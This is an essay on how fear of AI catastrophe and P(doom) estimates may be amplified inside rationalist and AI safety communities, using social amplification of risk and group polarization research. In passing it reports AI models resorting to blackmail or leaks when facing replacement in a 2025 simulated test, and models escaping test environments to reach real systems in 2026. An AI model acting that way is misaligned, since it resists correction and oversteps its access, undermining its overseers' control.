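# How fear of AI catastrophe grows inside close-knit rationalist and AI safety communities

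## The communities and the question

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason more accurately and act on what they conclude. It grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and artificial intelligence (AI) theorist, and is most concentrated in Berkeley, California. The AI safety community is made up of people who work or organise to prevent harm from advanced AI. The two overlap heavily, though the AI safety community is larger and more varied. Many members of both think that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans, and people who join often come to think these outcomes more likely than they did before. Some also come to feel much worse. The arguments they encounter may explain all of this change, or part of it may come from living, working and reading alongside people who already accept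 those arguments.

### Origins and overlap

Yudkowsky's interest in AI is older than LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that he founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, around 2000, and that modern work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, grew from his writing. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on probability, cognitive bias and clear thinking. He then wrote a Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons in the same style. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. Many prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them to enter the field. A typical early newcomer therefore learned both a method of thinking and a reason to fear AI from the same author.

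Other groups soon joined the network. In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality split off from MIRI to teach reasoning workshops. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, came to rank AI among its main concerns and now supplies much of the field's funding. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". That has changed. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, invited some 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). People who enter AI safety through such programmes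 may never have read the Sequences.

These communities have vague borders and no membership list. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invited answers even from people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent". The *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 respondents from Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large rationalist readership. Most blog readers presumably don't live with other rationalists, so findings about readers may not hold for people who do.

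### What makes them close-knit

In the Bay Area, housemates, colleagues and friends tend to be the same people. Ozy Brennan wrote *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), about the community's dysfunctional offshoots, as an insider whose interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Rationalists have lived in group houses since the first one, Benton House, which aimed to attract talented young people. According to Transformer, some researchers live with, date and spend time online with hardly anyone but one another.

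Work happens in a few shared places. *Open Thread 406*, a notice on Astral Codex Ten, lists job openings at Constellation, a Berkeley office building that houses much of the local AI safety scene. A short distance away is Lighthaven, a former hotel that takes up much of a city block, where rationalists regularly meet technology figures, as The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) reported. Lighthaven has been a campus for both communities since 2023, and LessWrong's page on *Lighthaven* lists MATS among the programmes it has hosted, along with LessOnline, a gathering for people who read and write on the forum. nomagicpill (2026), in *LessOnline 2026*, described employees of leading AI companies at dinner with hedge fund founders, and students talking late into the night wrapped in blankets. The post's subtitle credits the weekend with getting its author "AGI-,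 community-, and priority-pilled", which is to say won over on all three. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

Money and careers also connect people in these communities. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder in the field. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024 and is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported all this. Much of the research appears first on LessWrong, where discussion is quick and detailed. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted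 to talk to already worked with them.

Transformer warns that such a bubble encourages groupthink. Its main example is a research fad, in which researchers rushed into one method of studying the insides of AI models, and it does not measure anyone's fear. Close ties make it possible for people to influence each other's fear, but do not show that this happens or whether it raises or lowers fear.

### P(doom)

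P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term seems to have started in a LessWrong comment in 2009 and spread far beyond the forum in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. At Bay Area parties, people may start a conversation by asking "What's your P(doom)?" A probability needs a defined event, but people define "doom" differently.

Christiano showed how much this matters when he published several estimates in 2023. He gave a 22% chance that AI takes over and an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover. He gave 46% for the broadest event, that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Someone could quote any of these as "Christiano's P(doom)". *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers for the mildest outcome they would still call doom.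 Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count as doom a future in which humans lose control but survive. One respondent gave 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60% for loss of control without one. That person's P(doom) is either 15% or at least 60%, depending on the definition.

This also happens outside small polls. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, counting all causes, not only AI. In the 2021 *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, researchers at AI safety organisations answered two questions about the chance of the future losing most of its value. The median was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical safety research and 30% when it was AI systems failing to do what their operators intended.

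A P(doom) figure also depends on the conditions attached to it. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, has a P(doom) of 40% given AGI and 20% overall (0.5 × 0.4), and may quote either. Christiano put the risk of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said his own impression was more than 50%, but that taking other people's views into account lowered his estimate to 10–20%.

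So a newcomer whose estimate rises from 15% to 60% in her first year may have changed her mind about AI, or may only have picked up her housemates' definition. Smaller shifts are even weaker evidence of a changed mind. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, without having learned anything new.

People disagree about the risk itself as well as about definitions. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who has studied the Bay Area AI safety scene, told TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that some members think a hostile takeover is highly probable, while others think it is only possible. He had never heard anyone there call themselves a "doomer". In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field answered the same question about the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to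 95%, with a median of 25%, and a quarter of them gave about 14% or less. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* lists the safety educator Robert Miles at 90–99%, near the top of the range. A newcomer who hears mostly from people like Miles gets an unrepresentative sample of the community's views.

### The estimate and the distress

How much someone fears AI catastrophe can differ greatly from how likely they think it is. A researcher might put P(doom) at 50% but sleep well, pay into a pension and think about extinction mostly at work. A student might put it at 2% but lie awake, stop making plans beyond next summer and check the news about AI every hour. A survey of probabilities alone would make the researcher look more alarmed, though a doctor would worry about the student. Neither has miscalculated, because a 2% chance that everyone dies is a terrible prospect and no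 formula determines how bad a person should feel about it.

For that reason, the estimate and the distress need separate measurements, since a community could change one without changing the other. The student might move into a house of calm people who all estimate 30%, come to agree with them, and start sleeping again. The researcher might keep her estimate of 50% but begin to feel dread after a partner's panic attacks.

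Mike Blume told Brennan that he was coming out of a depressive and dysfunctional phase when he joined Benton House. He came to believe that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, and his mood and ability to get things done improved. He now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities. This is his own recollection, several other things in his life were improving at the time, and he gave no P(doom) for that period. He also thought that nobody could sustain that intensity forever. Still, taking the danger more seriously did not make him more miserable. Brennan, whose article is mostly about groups that went badly wrong, thinks most rationalists adjust about as well as Blume did, and found the wider community remarkably functional.

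### The isolated reader

The claim at issue is that a newcomer's estimate or distress rises more than it would if the same person read the same arguments alone. A newcomer is someone in roughly the first two years of regular contact. The comparison is with an imagined person who has the same temperament, education and starting opinion, and who reads the same material over the same period, but knows nobody in the community.

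Suppose the newcomer's estimate rises from 5% to 40% in a year, while her twin, who only reads the texts, reaches 30%. The arguments account for 25 points of the newcomer's 35-point rise, and social contact accounts for the other 10. Only those 10 points are social amplification. If the twin had reached 45%, social contact would have kept the newcomer's estimate 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which is attenuation. The same subtraction works for distress, measured on any scale, and the two results may differ in sign, since social contact may raise her estimate while lowering her distress, or the reverse.

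The twin reads the original texts, with their caveats and the published replies. Much of what happens in a group house therefore does not count as amplification. If a housemate explains an argument that the newcomer had never understood, and her estimate doubles, that is ordinary learning, because the twin's estimate would also rise once it understood the argument. News of an experiment is evidence whether it comes from a journal or a flatmate. Another person's opinion can be evidence too. If a competent researcher has studied the question independently and come away worried, a sensible reader gives that some weight, and the twin may do the same.

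A community amplifies a message when the way it spreads makes people more certain or more afraid than its content alone would. A friend may repeat "might" as "will". A newcomer may hear the same worry from five friends who all took it from one essay, and count it as five separate opinions. She may put the chance of catastrophe at 30% because 10% would sound naive to the people around her, and after some months come to believe it. Or her estimate might stay the same while she grows more afraid because the people she lives with are afraid.

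In Brennan's extreme version, you can get someone to believe nonsense by introducing them to four people who already believe it and keeping critics away, because it will then seem that "everyone" agrees. Brennan recommends checking the argument yourself, or asking someone outside the friend group whom nobody in it introduced to you. This is about as close as a real person can get to the isolated twin's position.

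An amplified estimate can still be the more accurate one, because "amplified" describes only where the estimate came from. If the true risk were 60%, a newcomer whose friends had nudged her from 20% to 50% would be closer to the truth than her twin at 30%, though partly for bad reasons.

Nobody can observe the twin. Comparing a newcomer with her past self does not solve the problem, because the world changes too. Someone who joined in 2023 and had grown far more worried by 2026 also lived through three years of very fast progress in AI.

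### Three explanations for a high figure

Suppose a survey found that residents of Berkeley group houses give a median P(doom) of 40%, and that people of the same age and schooling elsewhere give 5%. (Both numbers are invented.) One explanation is selection, meaning that people who already feared AI moved in, while those who found the fear silly never came or soon left. A second is evidence. The residents have spent more time on the subject, and knowing more about it may lead to a higher estimate. The third is amplification, meaning that living and talking together raised the residents' estimates beyond what the arguments alone would have.

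All three could operate in the same house, or even in the same person, and the 35-point gap doesn't show how much each contributes. A gap in distress is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anxious people may be more likely to join, bad news may frighten anyone who follows it closely, and living in a frightened household may make its members even more frightened.

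## How a warning changes as it passes from person to person

Nobody can read every technical report on AI, so even careful people hear about many of them from a forum post or a friend. Whoever passes a report on has to shorten it, and may also add an opinion, a tone or a mistake. Researchers who study other hazards, such as vaccines and nuclear power, have a framework for describing these changes, and a few laboratory experiments have measured them.

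### The social amplification of risk framework

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why the public often worries about different things from the experts. They used the term "amplification" for cases where a hazard that experts rate as fairly minor becomes a focus of public concern and political activity. They used "attenuation" for cases where a hazard that experts consider more serious, such as radon gas, car accidents or smoking, gets far less attention. They proposed that both arise as information travels through society.

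*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews the idea in its title and the research that followed. The framework starts with signals, which are pieces of information about a hazard. Signals pass through amplification stations. A station is any person, group or medium that receives a message about a risk, alters it and passes it on. It can be a scientist, a newspaper, a government agency, a circle of friends, or someone who hears a warning and mentions it to a flatmate. Despite the name, a station may weaken a signal as well as strengthen it.

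The framework has five stages. People first filter incoming signals, since they can attend to only a few. They decode and reframe what is left, then draw inferences from it. Next they attach social values to it, deciding what it implies about how people and institutions should act. Finally, they change their behaviour.

In June 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic reported a safety test in which it placed 16 AI models in simulated companies. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information when they faced replacement or had conflicting goals. Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that the researchers had deliberately restricted the harmless options and that everything happened in simulation. Such a test can reveal a dangerous mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary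 use.

The rest of this example is invented. A forum user summarises the report. He has room for only four paragraphs, so he keeps the blackmail and leaves out the limits on the model's options. He also presents a stress test as a discovery about what AI "does when threatened". A newcomer reads his summary and infers that models want to survive and that stronger ones will fight harder. At dinner she tells her housemates that AIs blackmail people who try to switch them off. The conversation turns to values, and people say that the companies are reckless and that no decent person would work for one. A week later, one housemate cancels a job interview and another stops paying into his pension. A sceptic at the same dinner could have weakened the warning just as easily by mentioning only that the scenario was artificial.

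Kasperson and colleagues call the later consequences ripples. Around a hazardous industrial site, these include lost sales, falling house prices, higher insurance costs and political pressure. Ripples can also change the original risk. When frightening stories lead parents to refuse a vaccine, more children catch the disease. The housemate who cancelled his interview might have made the company's models slightly safer, or slightly more dangerous, if he had joined.

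The newcomer's conclusion could still be right for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. These incidents are a good reason to worry about AI, but they don't make her account of the 2025 test accurate.

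### What survives ten retellings

The framework doesn't predict how much a message will change, or in which direction. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) measured both in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using a setup similar to the game of telephone. The topic was Triclosan, an antibacterial chemical of disputed safety found in everyday products. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results, then, with the computer off, discussed Triclosan with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. There were 15 chains, and the analysis covered up to ten people in each.

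Most of the content disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. Speakers along the way introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also grew less alike. On average, one chain's first conversation lacked 53% of the information in another's first conversation. Between tenth conversations, the figure was 87%. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding, although everyone at the start had read the same six articles.

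Negative statements survived better than positive ones. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth position, and the number of positive statements to about 11%. Participants who rated Triclosan as more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep alarming ones, while those who rated it as safer tended to do the reverse, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

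To see how listeners responded, the researchers asked each person to mark a line running from "not dangerous at all" (0) to "extremely dangerous" (1), before and after the conversation. They defined the message signal as the share of negative statements among all positive and negative ones. Their rule for the effect of one on the other is:

new perception = old perception + s × (message signal − old perception)

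Here s is the strength of social influence, from 0 (the listener ignores the message) to 1 (the listener adopts it completely). In the experiment, s was about 0.45, so listeners moved a little less than halfway towards the message. Someone who starts at 0.30 and hears a message with a signal of 0.80 moves to 0.30 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.525. These numbers are ratings of danger, not probabilities.

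This rule is a simplification, because the line that best fitted the participants' answers also subtracted 0.14 from everyone's change, which would put the same listener at only 0.385. One possible reason for the subtraction is that the two ratings had different subjects. The first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, rather than about Triclosan, because almost nobody had heard of it.

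Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains, in which each person follows the rule and also shifts the message towards her own view before passing it on. (The preprint's formula for this shift seems to have its signs reversed, since it makes worried speakers add reassuring statements, which contradicts the experiment and the simulation's results.) In a chain of very worried people, a message with ten positive and ten negative statements soon became alarming. By the end it reflected what the group already believed and no longer changed anyone's mind. In a chain of unworried people, messages became reassuring in the same way. Even in a neutral group, a neutral message could drift to either extreme by chance.

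So whether retelling makes a message more or less frightening depends on who retells it. The real participants started with an average rating of about 0.65, which may partly explain why negative statements lasted. If the model is right, a balanced report on AI should become bleaker when worried housemates retell it to one another, and more comforting when sceptical colleagues do.

### Dread, and a second look at the facts

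Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether retelling works differently for risks more frightening than triclosan. They focused on "dread risks", that is, risks that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Nuclear accidents and terrorism are standard examples, and human extinction caused by AI has all four features. The study placed 154 participants in 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, a less dreaded topic. The first person in each chain read four articles covering both benefits and dangers, then wrote a message for the next person, who read it and wrote another.

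Negative statements made up 74% of all positive and negative statements in the chains about nuclear energy and 65% in those about food additives. The negative share rose significantly with each retelling for nuclear energy but not for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded topics become negative faster, but their direct test found no significant difference in the rise between the two topics. Participants' ratings of the danger also rose by about the same amount for both. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people write more negatively about dreaded topics, but it is weak evidence that retelling amplifies dread more than other fears.

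The study also tested whether reading the original sources would correct the message. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person read only the fifth person's message in one branch, and also read the four original articles in the other. Those who read the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't, and introduced more new information. Yet their messages were not significantly less negative. Jagiello and Hills suggest that these readers had already learned from the fifth person's message which parts of the articles mattered. That may be so, but each branch had only seven chains per topic, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

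People who said they knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages, and negative messages changed their opinions less. Among the least knowledgeable third of participants, the correlation between the negativity they received and their change of opinion was 0.54, compared with 0.34 among the most knowledgeable third. A newcomer to AI safety who has read little about the subject is probably more like the least knowledgeable participants, and a researcher with ten years' experience is probably more like the most knowledgeable.

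People sometimes pass on reassurance more readily than warnings. In the network experiment *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants could send their neighbours either danger signals or safe signals. Safe signals were more likely than danger signals to set off a chain of signals. In the first round with a real disaster, false reassurance spread further than true warnings, but in later rounds the warnings spread further.

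### Retelling under stress

*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a frightened household will not necessarily amplify warnings. In the experiment, about half of the participants took a standard stress test, giving a job-interview speech and doing mental arithmetic before two expressionless interviewers in white coats. The others did a quiet version with no audience. Everyone then read the six Triclosan articles and wrote a message about them for another participant. The analysis covered 141 people.

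On a scale from 0 to 100, concern about triclosan rose by 23 points in the calm group and 11 in the stressed group. The influence rule's s was 0.43 for calm readers, close to the earlier estimate, and 0.23 for stressed ones. Negative sentences made up 43% of the calm group's messages and 37% of the stressed group's. People with larger rises in the stress hormone cortisol showed smaller increases in concern, perhaps because the body damps down anxiety after a shock.

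Participants who felt stressed showed the opposite pattern. Those who reported more stress when answering the questions were also more concerned about Triclosan, and those who had arrived feeling stressed wrote more negative messages. These correlations were small, between about 0.2 and 0.3. The stress also came from public speaking and had nothing to do with chemicals, which is an important difference from life in a worried community. Popovic and colleagues note that when the risk itself causes the stress, people may become more alert to bad news about it. Someone who is tense because of AI may therefore behave more like the participants who felt stressed than like those with high cortisol after a speech.

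The word "social" in the paper's title could mislead, because participants formed their opinions by reading alone. The calm group's rise of 23 points therefore occurred without any discussion with friends. The writers also did not shift the balance between positive and negative sentences towards the negative. In the articles, 36% of sentences were negative and 9% positive, so 80% of the sentences that took a side were negative. Based on the group averages, that share was 77% for the calm writers and 73% for the stressed ones. Calm writers included more negative sentences mainly because they left out neutral ones.

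Kasperson and colleagues slightly misdescribe this study in their 2022 review. They write that stressed people "attenuated risk via social media", but each participant wrote a single message for one other person, in a laboratory. Even experts on amplification can introduce an error when they summarize an experiment in one sentence.

None of these experiments was about AI. Participants in the Triclosan and nuclear studies judged how dangerous something was, and Popovic and colleagues asked theirs how concerned they felt. No participants gave a probability, and the researchers didn't check whether participants were still worried the next day. The results are better evidence of how messages change than of anyone's P(doom) or lasting distress.

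### A resignation and its retellings

In September 2026 an AI warning reached an enormous audience, and the original is public, so anyone can compare it with the retellings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His resignation "letter" was a thread of seven posts, in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and of "gambling with our lives". In the most disputed post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The Associated Press based the report that Fortune carried on his posts, because neither he nor either company had yet replied to its questions.

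That is a claim about what other people think, and it contains the word "could". Retellings altered both parts. In the Associated Press version, only "some" of those working on AI held the belief, and the danger was that AI could "threaten human life", which is milder than killing everyone. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) made the claim stronger, opening with the line "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" and attributing it to Coxon. This turned his report of other people's belief into his own flat statement, though the editorial quoted his actual sentence a few lines later.

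The date changed too. Zeteo's headline replaced the end of the decade with "Very Soon", while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summarised the thread as the view that AI "could end humanity", with no date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The blogger paddo (2026) quoted this correctly in *I Agree With Jacob*, but the post's summary gives "over 10% this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the estimate more alarming to anyone who reads only the summary.

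Several accounts changed the speaker's credentials. Coxon had written that he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him as a former safety researcher. Fortune's headline referred to three years "at the lab", but he had split those years between two companies. According to paddo, he had joined Anthropic only in July, though the same paragraph gives his time there as four months, which cannot be right either. Listeners judge a warning partly by who gives it, and a safety researcher with three years at Anthropic sounds like a better witness than a pretraining researcher who had been there since the summer.

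Some retellings added to Coxon's warning or simplified it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) put "Code Red" in its headline, though the phrase doesn't appear in the posts it quotes. In *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout (2026) urged readers to read the whole thread, then summarized it as saying that the companies' leaders are doing nothing about the danger. This simplified Coxon's fourth post, where he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must win the race themselves because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Coxon also made his own warning more vivid. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that AI development does not look very different from "Terminator".

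Two of the stronger versions of the warning came from people who thought it was absurd. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, wrote that Coxon "suggests we are on a collision course with human extinction, and soon", and called the idea preposterous. Issues & Insights set its altered quotation beside old predictions of famine and climate disaster. In the terms of the Triclosan study, these writers made the content more extreme while sending a reassuring signal. Sceptics can have their own reason to drop a "could", because an exaggerated claim is easier to dismiss.

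Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had already said much the same as Coxon. Yet according to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, against 6 million for the post in which Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, in which people still employed at the companies agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Hubinger's endorsement the next morning. In the framework's terms, Hubinger was a second station who added authority to the signal. Careful publicity may also have helped, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared.

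These retellings are too few to show whether exaggeration or softening was more common. They also come from journalists and bloggers, because conversations in group houses leave no record.

### Two objections to the framework

Critics of the framework argue that nobody can test it. If every station may strengthen or weaken a signal, any outcome fits, and the framework can only describe events afterward. Kasperson and colleagues partly concede this, calling it a conceptual framework and not a theory. They also acknowledge that researchers often count reposts or news stories because the framework offers no way to measure amplification. Such counts can mislead. Coxon's first post had 164,000 reposts by 13 September, but some people who shared it may have been laughing at it.

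The framework's defenders reply that it can be useful without making predictions, because it helps researchers organise what they know and notice what they have overlooked. One study in the review used it to understand why warning signs of the opioid crisis in the United States produced such a muted response before 2011, but the researchers could not use it to judge whether a given response was appropriate. Applied to worried AI communities, the framework suggests where to look for distortion but does not show that any has occurred. The chain experiments are better evidence because they tested predictions that could fail, and the one about dread partly did.

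The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected more fundamentally that the framework treats the expert assessment as correct and everything after it as distortion. This may do little harm for radon, because experts can count lung cancers. AI catastrophe has no such baseline, and the leaders in the field who answered the February 2026 survey disagreed enormously. A newcomer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% gives a higher estimate than some experts and a lower one than others, so "amplified" cannot mean "higher than the experts say".

 

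In reply, the risk researchers Busby and Duckett and their colleagues proposed a more relativistic approach. They study how people with different amounts of knowledge and power shape one another's responses to a risk, without deciding whose response is right. This avoids Rayner's objection, but it doesn't tell a frightened newcomer whether her fear is out of proportion, which is usually what she wants to know. A more modest option is to compare each retelling with its source. Anyone can check whether "could" became "can", or ten years became four, without knowing the true risk. The missing baseline is a bigger problem when researchers try to measure how far a whole community has shifted.

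### Strangers in a chain and friends with a link

Most of the differences between a laboratory chain and a circle of friends make facts more likely to get lost in the laboratory. Each participant heard one account, once, from a stranger, about a subject she knew little or nothing about. In the Triclosan study, she also could not look anything up. Members of the AI safety community can usually open the original report in seconds, and forum commenters often correct bad summaries, although votes and rankings influence which corrections people see.

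Access to the original helps only people who read it, and perhaps only partly. The closest test of this is Jagiello and Hills's split chains, where the original articles corrected the facts much more than the tone. Friends who have all read the same report might agree on what the experimenters did and still share a bleaker impression of it than the text supports.

Hearing several accounts of a warning is not always a good substitute for reading the source. In *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2023) modelled messages that pass along chains and sometimes change or get lost on the way. With enough separate chains, a listener can work out the truth if she knows exactly how often "safe" turns into "dangerous" and how often the reverse happens. If she is even slightly unsure which change is more common, she learns nothing from long chains,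 however many she hears. This result does not strictly apply to dinner conversation, which is usually only two or three steps from the source. But in the typical Triclosan chain, more than half of the information was lost after one step.

Unlike strangers, friends also know each other's habits. A newcomer may learn that one housemate always exaggerates and another reads the footnotes, and adjust for both. But she probably trusts her friends more than she would a stranger in a laboratory, so their opinions may influence her more. Messages in laboratory chains also pass in only one direction, whereas friends reply to each other, and someone who voices a worry can hear it again days later from somebody else.

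## Discussion among people who already agree

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how this kind of conversation changes opinions. Their best-known finding is group polarization, the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after discussing the matter together. It predicts that mildly worried people who discuss AI with one another will become more worried, and that mild sceptics who do the same will become more sceptical.

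### From the risky shift to group polarization

Researchers first took the effect for a tendency toward risk. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a risky one with a better possible outcome. In a typical problem of this kind, a writer called Helen can attempt an ambitious novel that might fail, and participants mark the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 up to certainty, at which she should go ahead. After discussing such problems in groups, Stoner's participants recommended considerably more risk than before, which researchers named the "risky shift". According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, one early explanation was that people in a large group feel less responsible for the decision.

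That cannot explain why some groups become more cautious. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, credit Myers and Arenson with showing in 1972 that discussion pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leaned. Moscovici and Zavalloni had found the same pattern in political attitudes in 1969. Their French students thought well of Charles de Gaulle and poorly of Americans, and held both opinions more strongly after talking. According to Brauer and colleagues, more than 200 studies had found similar results by 1995 in groups whose members all started on the same side.

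People can also come to agree without polarizing. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* contrasts polarization with a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, in which people called out how far they thought a point of light had moved, and their estimates settled on middling values. Suppose four friends put P(doom) at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, an average of 25%. If they all move to 25%, they have only converged, whereas if they all move to 35%, their average has also risen, even though the most worried friend has lowered their estimate.

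Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups, some from liberal Boulder and some from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and global warming, a topic fairly close to AI risk. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Participants' anonymous answers shifted too, so they were not just being agreeable in public. The sample was small, but on global warming the same procedure made people in one city keener to act against a hazard and people in the other less keen.

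In 2016, Keating, Van Boven and Judd again found that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme, this time among Americans who shared political views. The participants also underestimated how much the discussion had changed them. A newcomer's account of how little her friends have influenced her is therefore poor evidence, unless she wrote down her estimate of the risk at the start.

The shift from a single discussion is usually modest. In one of Brauer and colleagues' experiments, 16 minutes of discussion moved the average attitude from 8.36 to 8.85 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 14 is as extreme as possible. Months of discussion might move attitudes much further, or the shift might stop growing after a few evenings.

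These findings are hard to apply to P(doom). An attitude scale has a neutral middle, which shows which way a group leans, but a probability scale does not. People who all say 20% think survival is much more likely than catastrophe, yet they are far more worried than most of their neighbours, so it is unclear whether discussion should move them towards 0% or 40%. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them run in West Germany, on probability estimates, negotiating positions and risk taking. It interprets the results using the two main theories of polarization, which concern the arguments people hear and the people they compare themselves with. Under either theory, a group at 20% could move up or down, depending on what its members know and whom they admire.

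These experiments also measured opinions, not distress.

### A one-sided pool of arguments

According to persuasive arguments theory, people polarize because they learn new arguments from one another. Each person knows only some of the arguments for and against a view, and in a discussion people mostly mention the ones that support their own side. If they all lean the same way, most of the new arguments they hear will push them further in that direction.

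Take an invented reading group with five members. Each knows one argument for high AI risk that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same argument against. Suppose that each argument for high risk doubles the odds of catastrophe, that the argument against halves them, and that everyone would say 10% if she knew no arguments at all. (A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.) Before the meeting, each member's two arguments cancel out, so she says 10%. At the meeting, everyone explains her own argument, and each member now has five doublings and one halving:

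1/9 × 2⁵ × 1/2 = 16/9

Odds of 16 to 9 correspond to a probability of 64%. Nobody exaggerated or gave in to pressure. The argument against may have come up five times, but it counted only once, because everyone already knew it.

If the five arguments are sound and separate, and there is only one good reply, then 64% is the right answer. The isolated twin would reach it too after reading all six arguments, so this would be ordinary learning. But the arguments known to the group may not be representative of all those that exist. If people outside know four more arguments against, each as strong as the first, a reader who found all ten would be back at 10%. The arguments may also overlap. If the five are really two ideas in different words, members should double the odds only twice, which gives 18% after counting the one reply.

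Real groups share information less efficiently than this. In 1985 Stasser and Titus found that groups spend much of their time on information everyone already has, and often fail to bring out what only one member knows. The reading group might spend half the evening on the counterargument everyone already knows and barely change its estimates.

Still, the theory has done well in experiments. Participants shift when they read new arguments without learning what anyone else thinks. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) reports an experiment in which both the number and the persuasiveness of the arguments mattered. A version of the theory in which people average the arguments they hear could not explain the effect of number, because five equally good arguments would be no more convincing than one. In the reading group, however, each new argument adds to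 the last.

The theory also applies to mixed groups. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that brought together subgroups with opposing views. The gap between the subgroups should grow if people mainly want to stand well with their own side, but shrink if they mainly respond to arguments, because each side hears new ones. The gap shrank a great deal, and although the usual polarization also appeared, it was small by comparison. On this evidence, a group's membership matters more than how long its members talk, so forecasting exercises that mix AI sceptics with worried experts are especially interesting.

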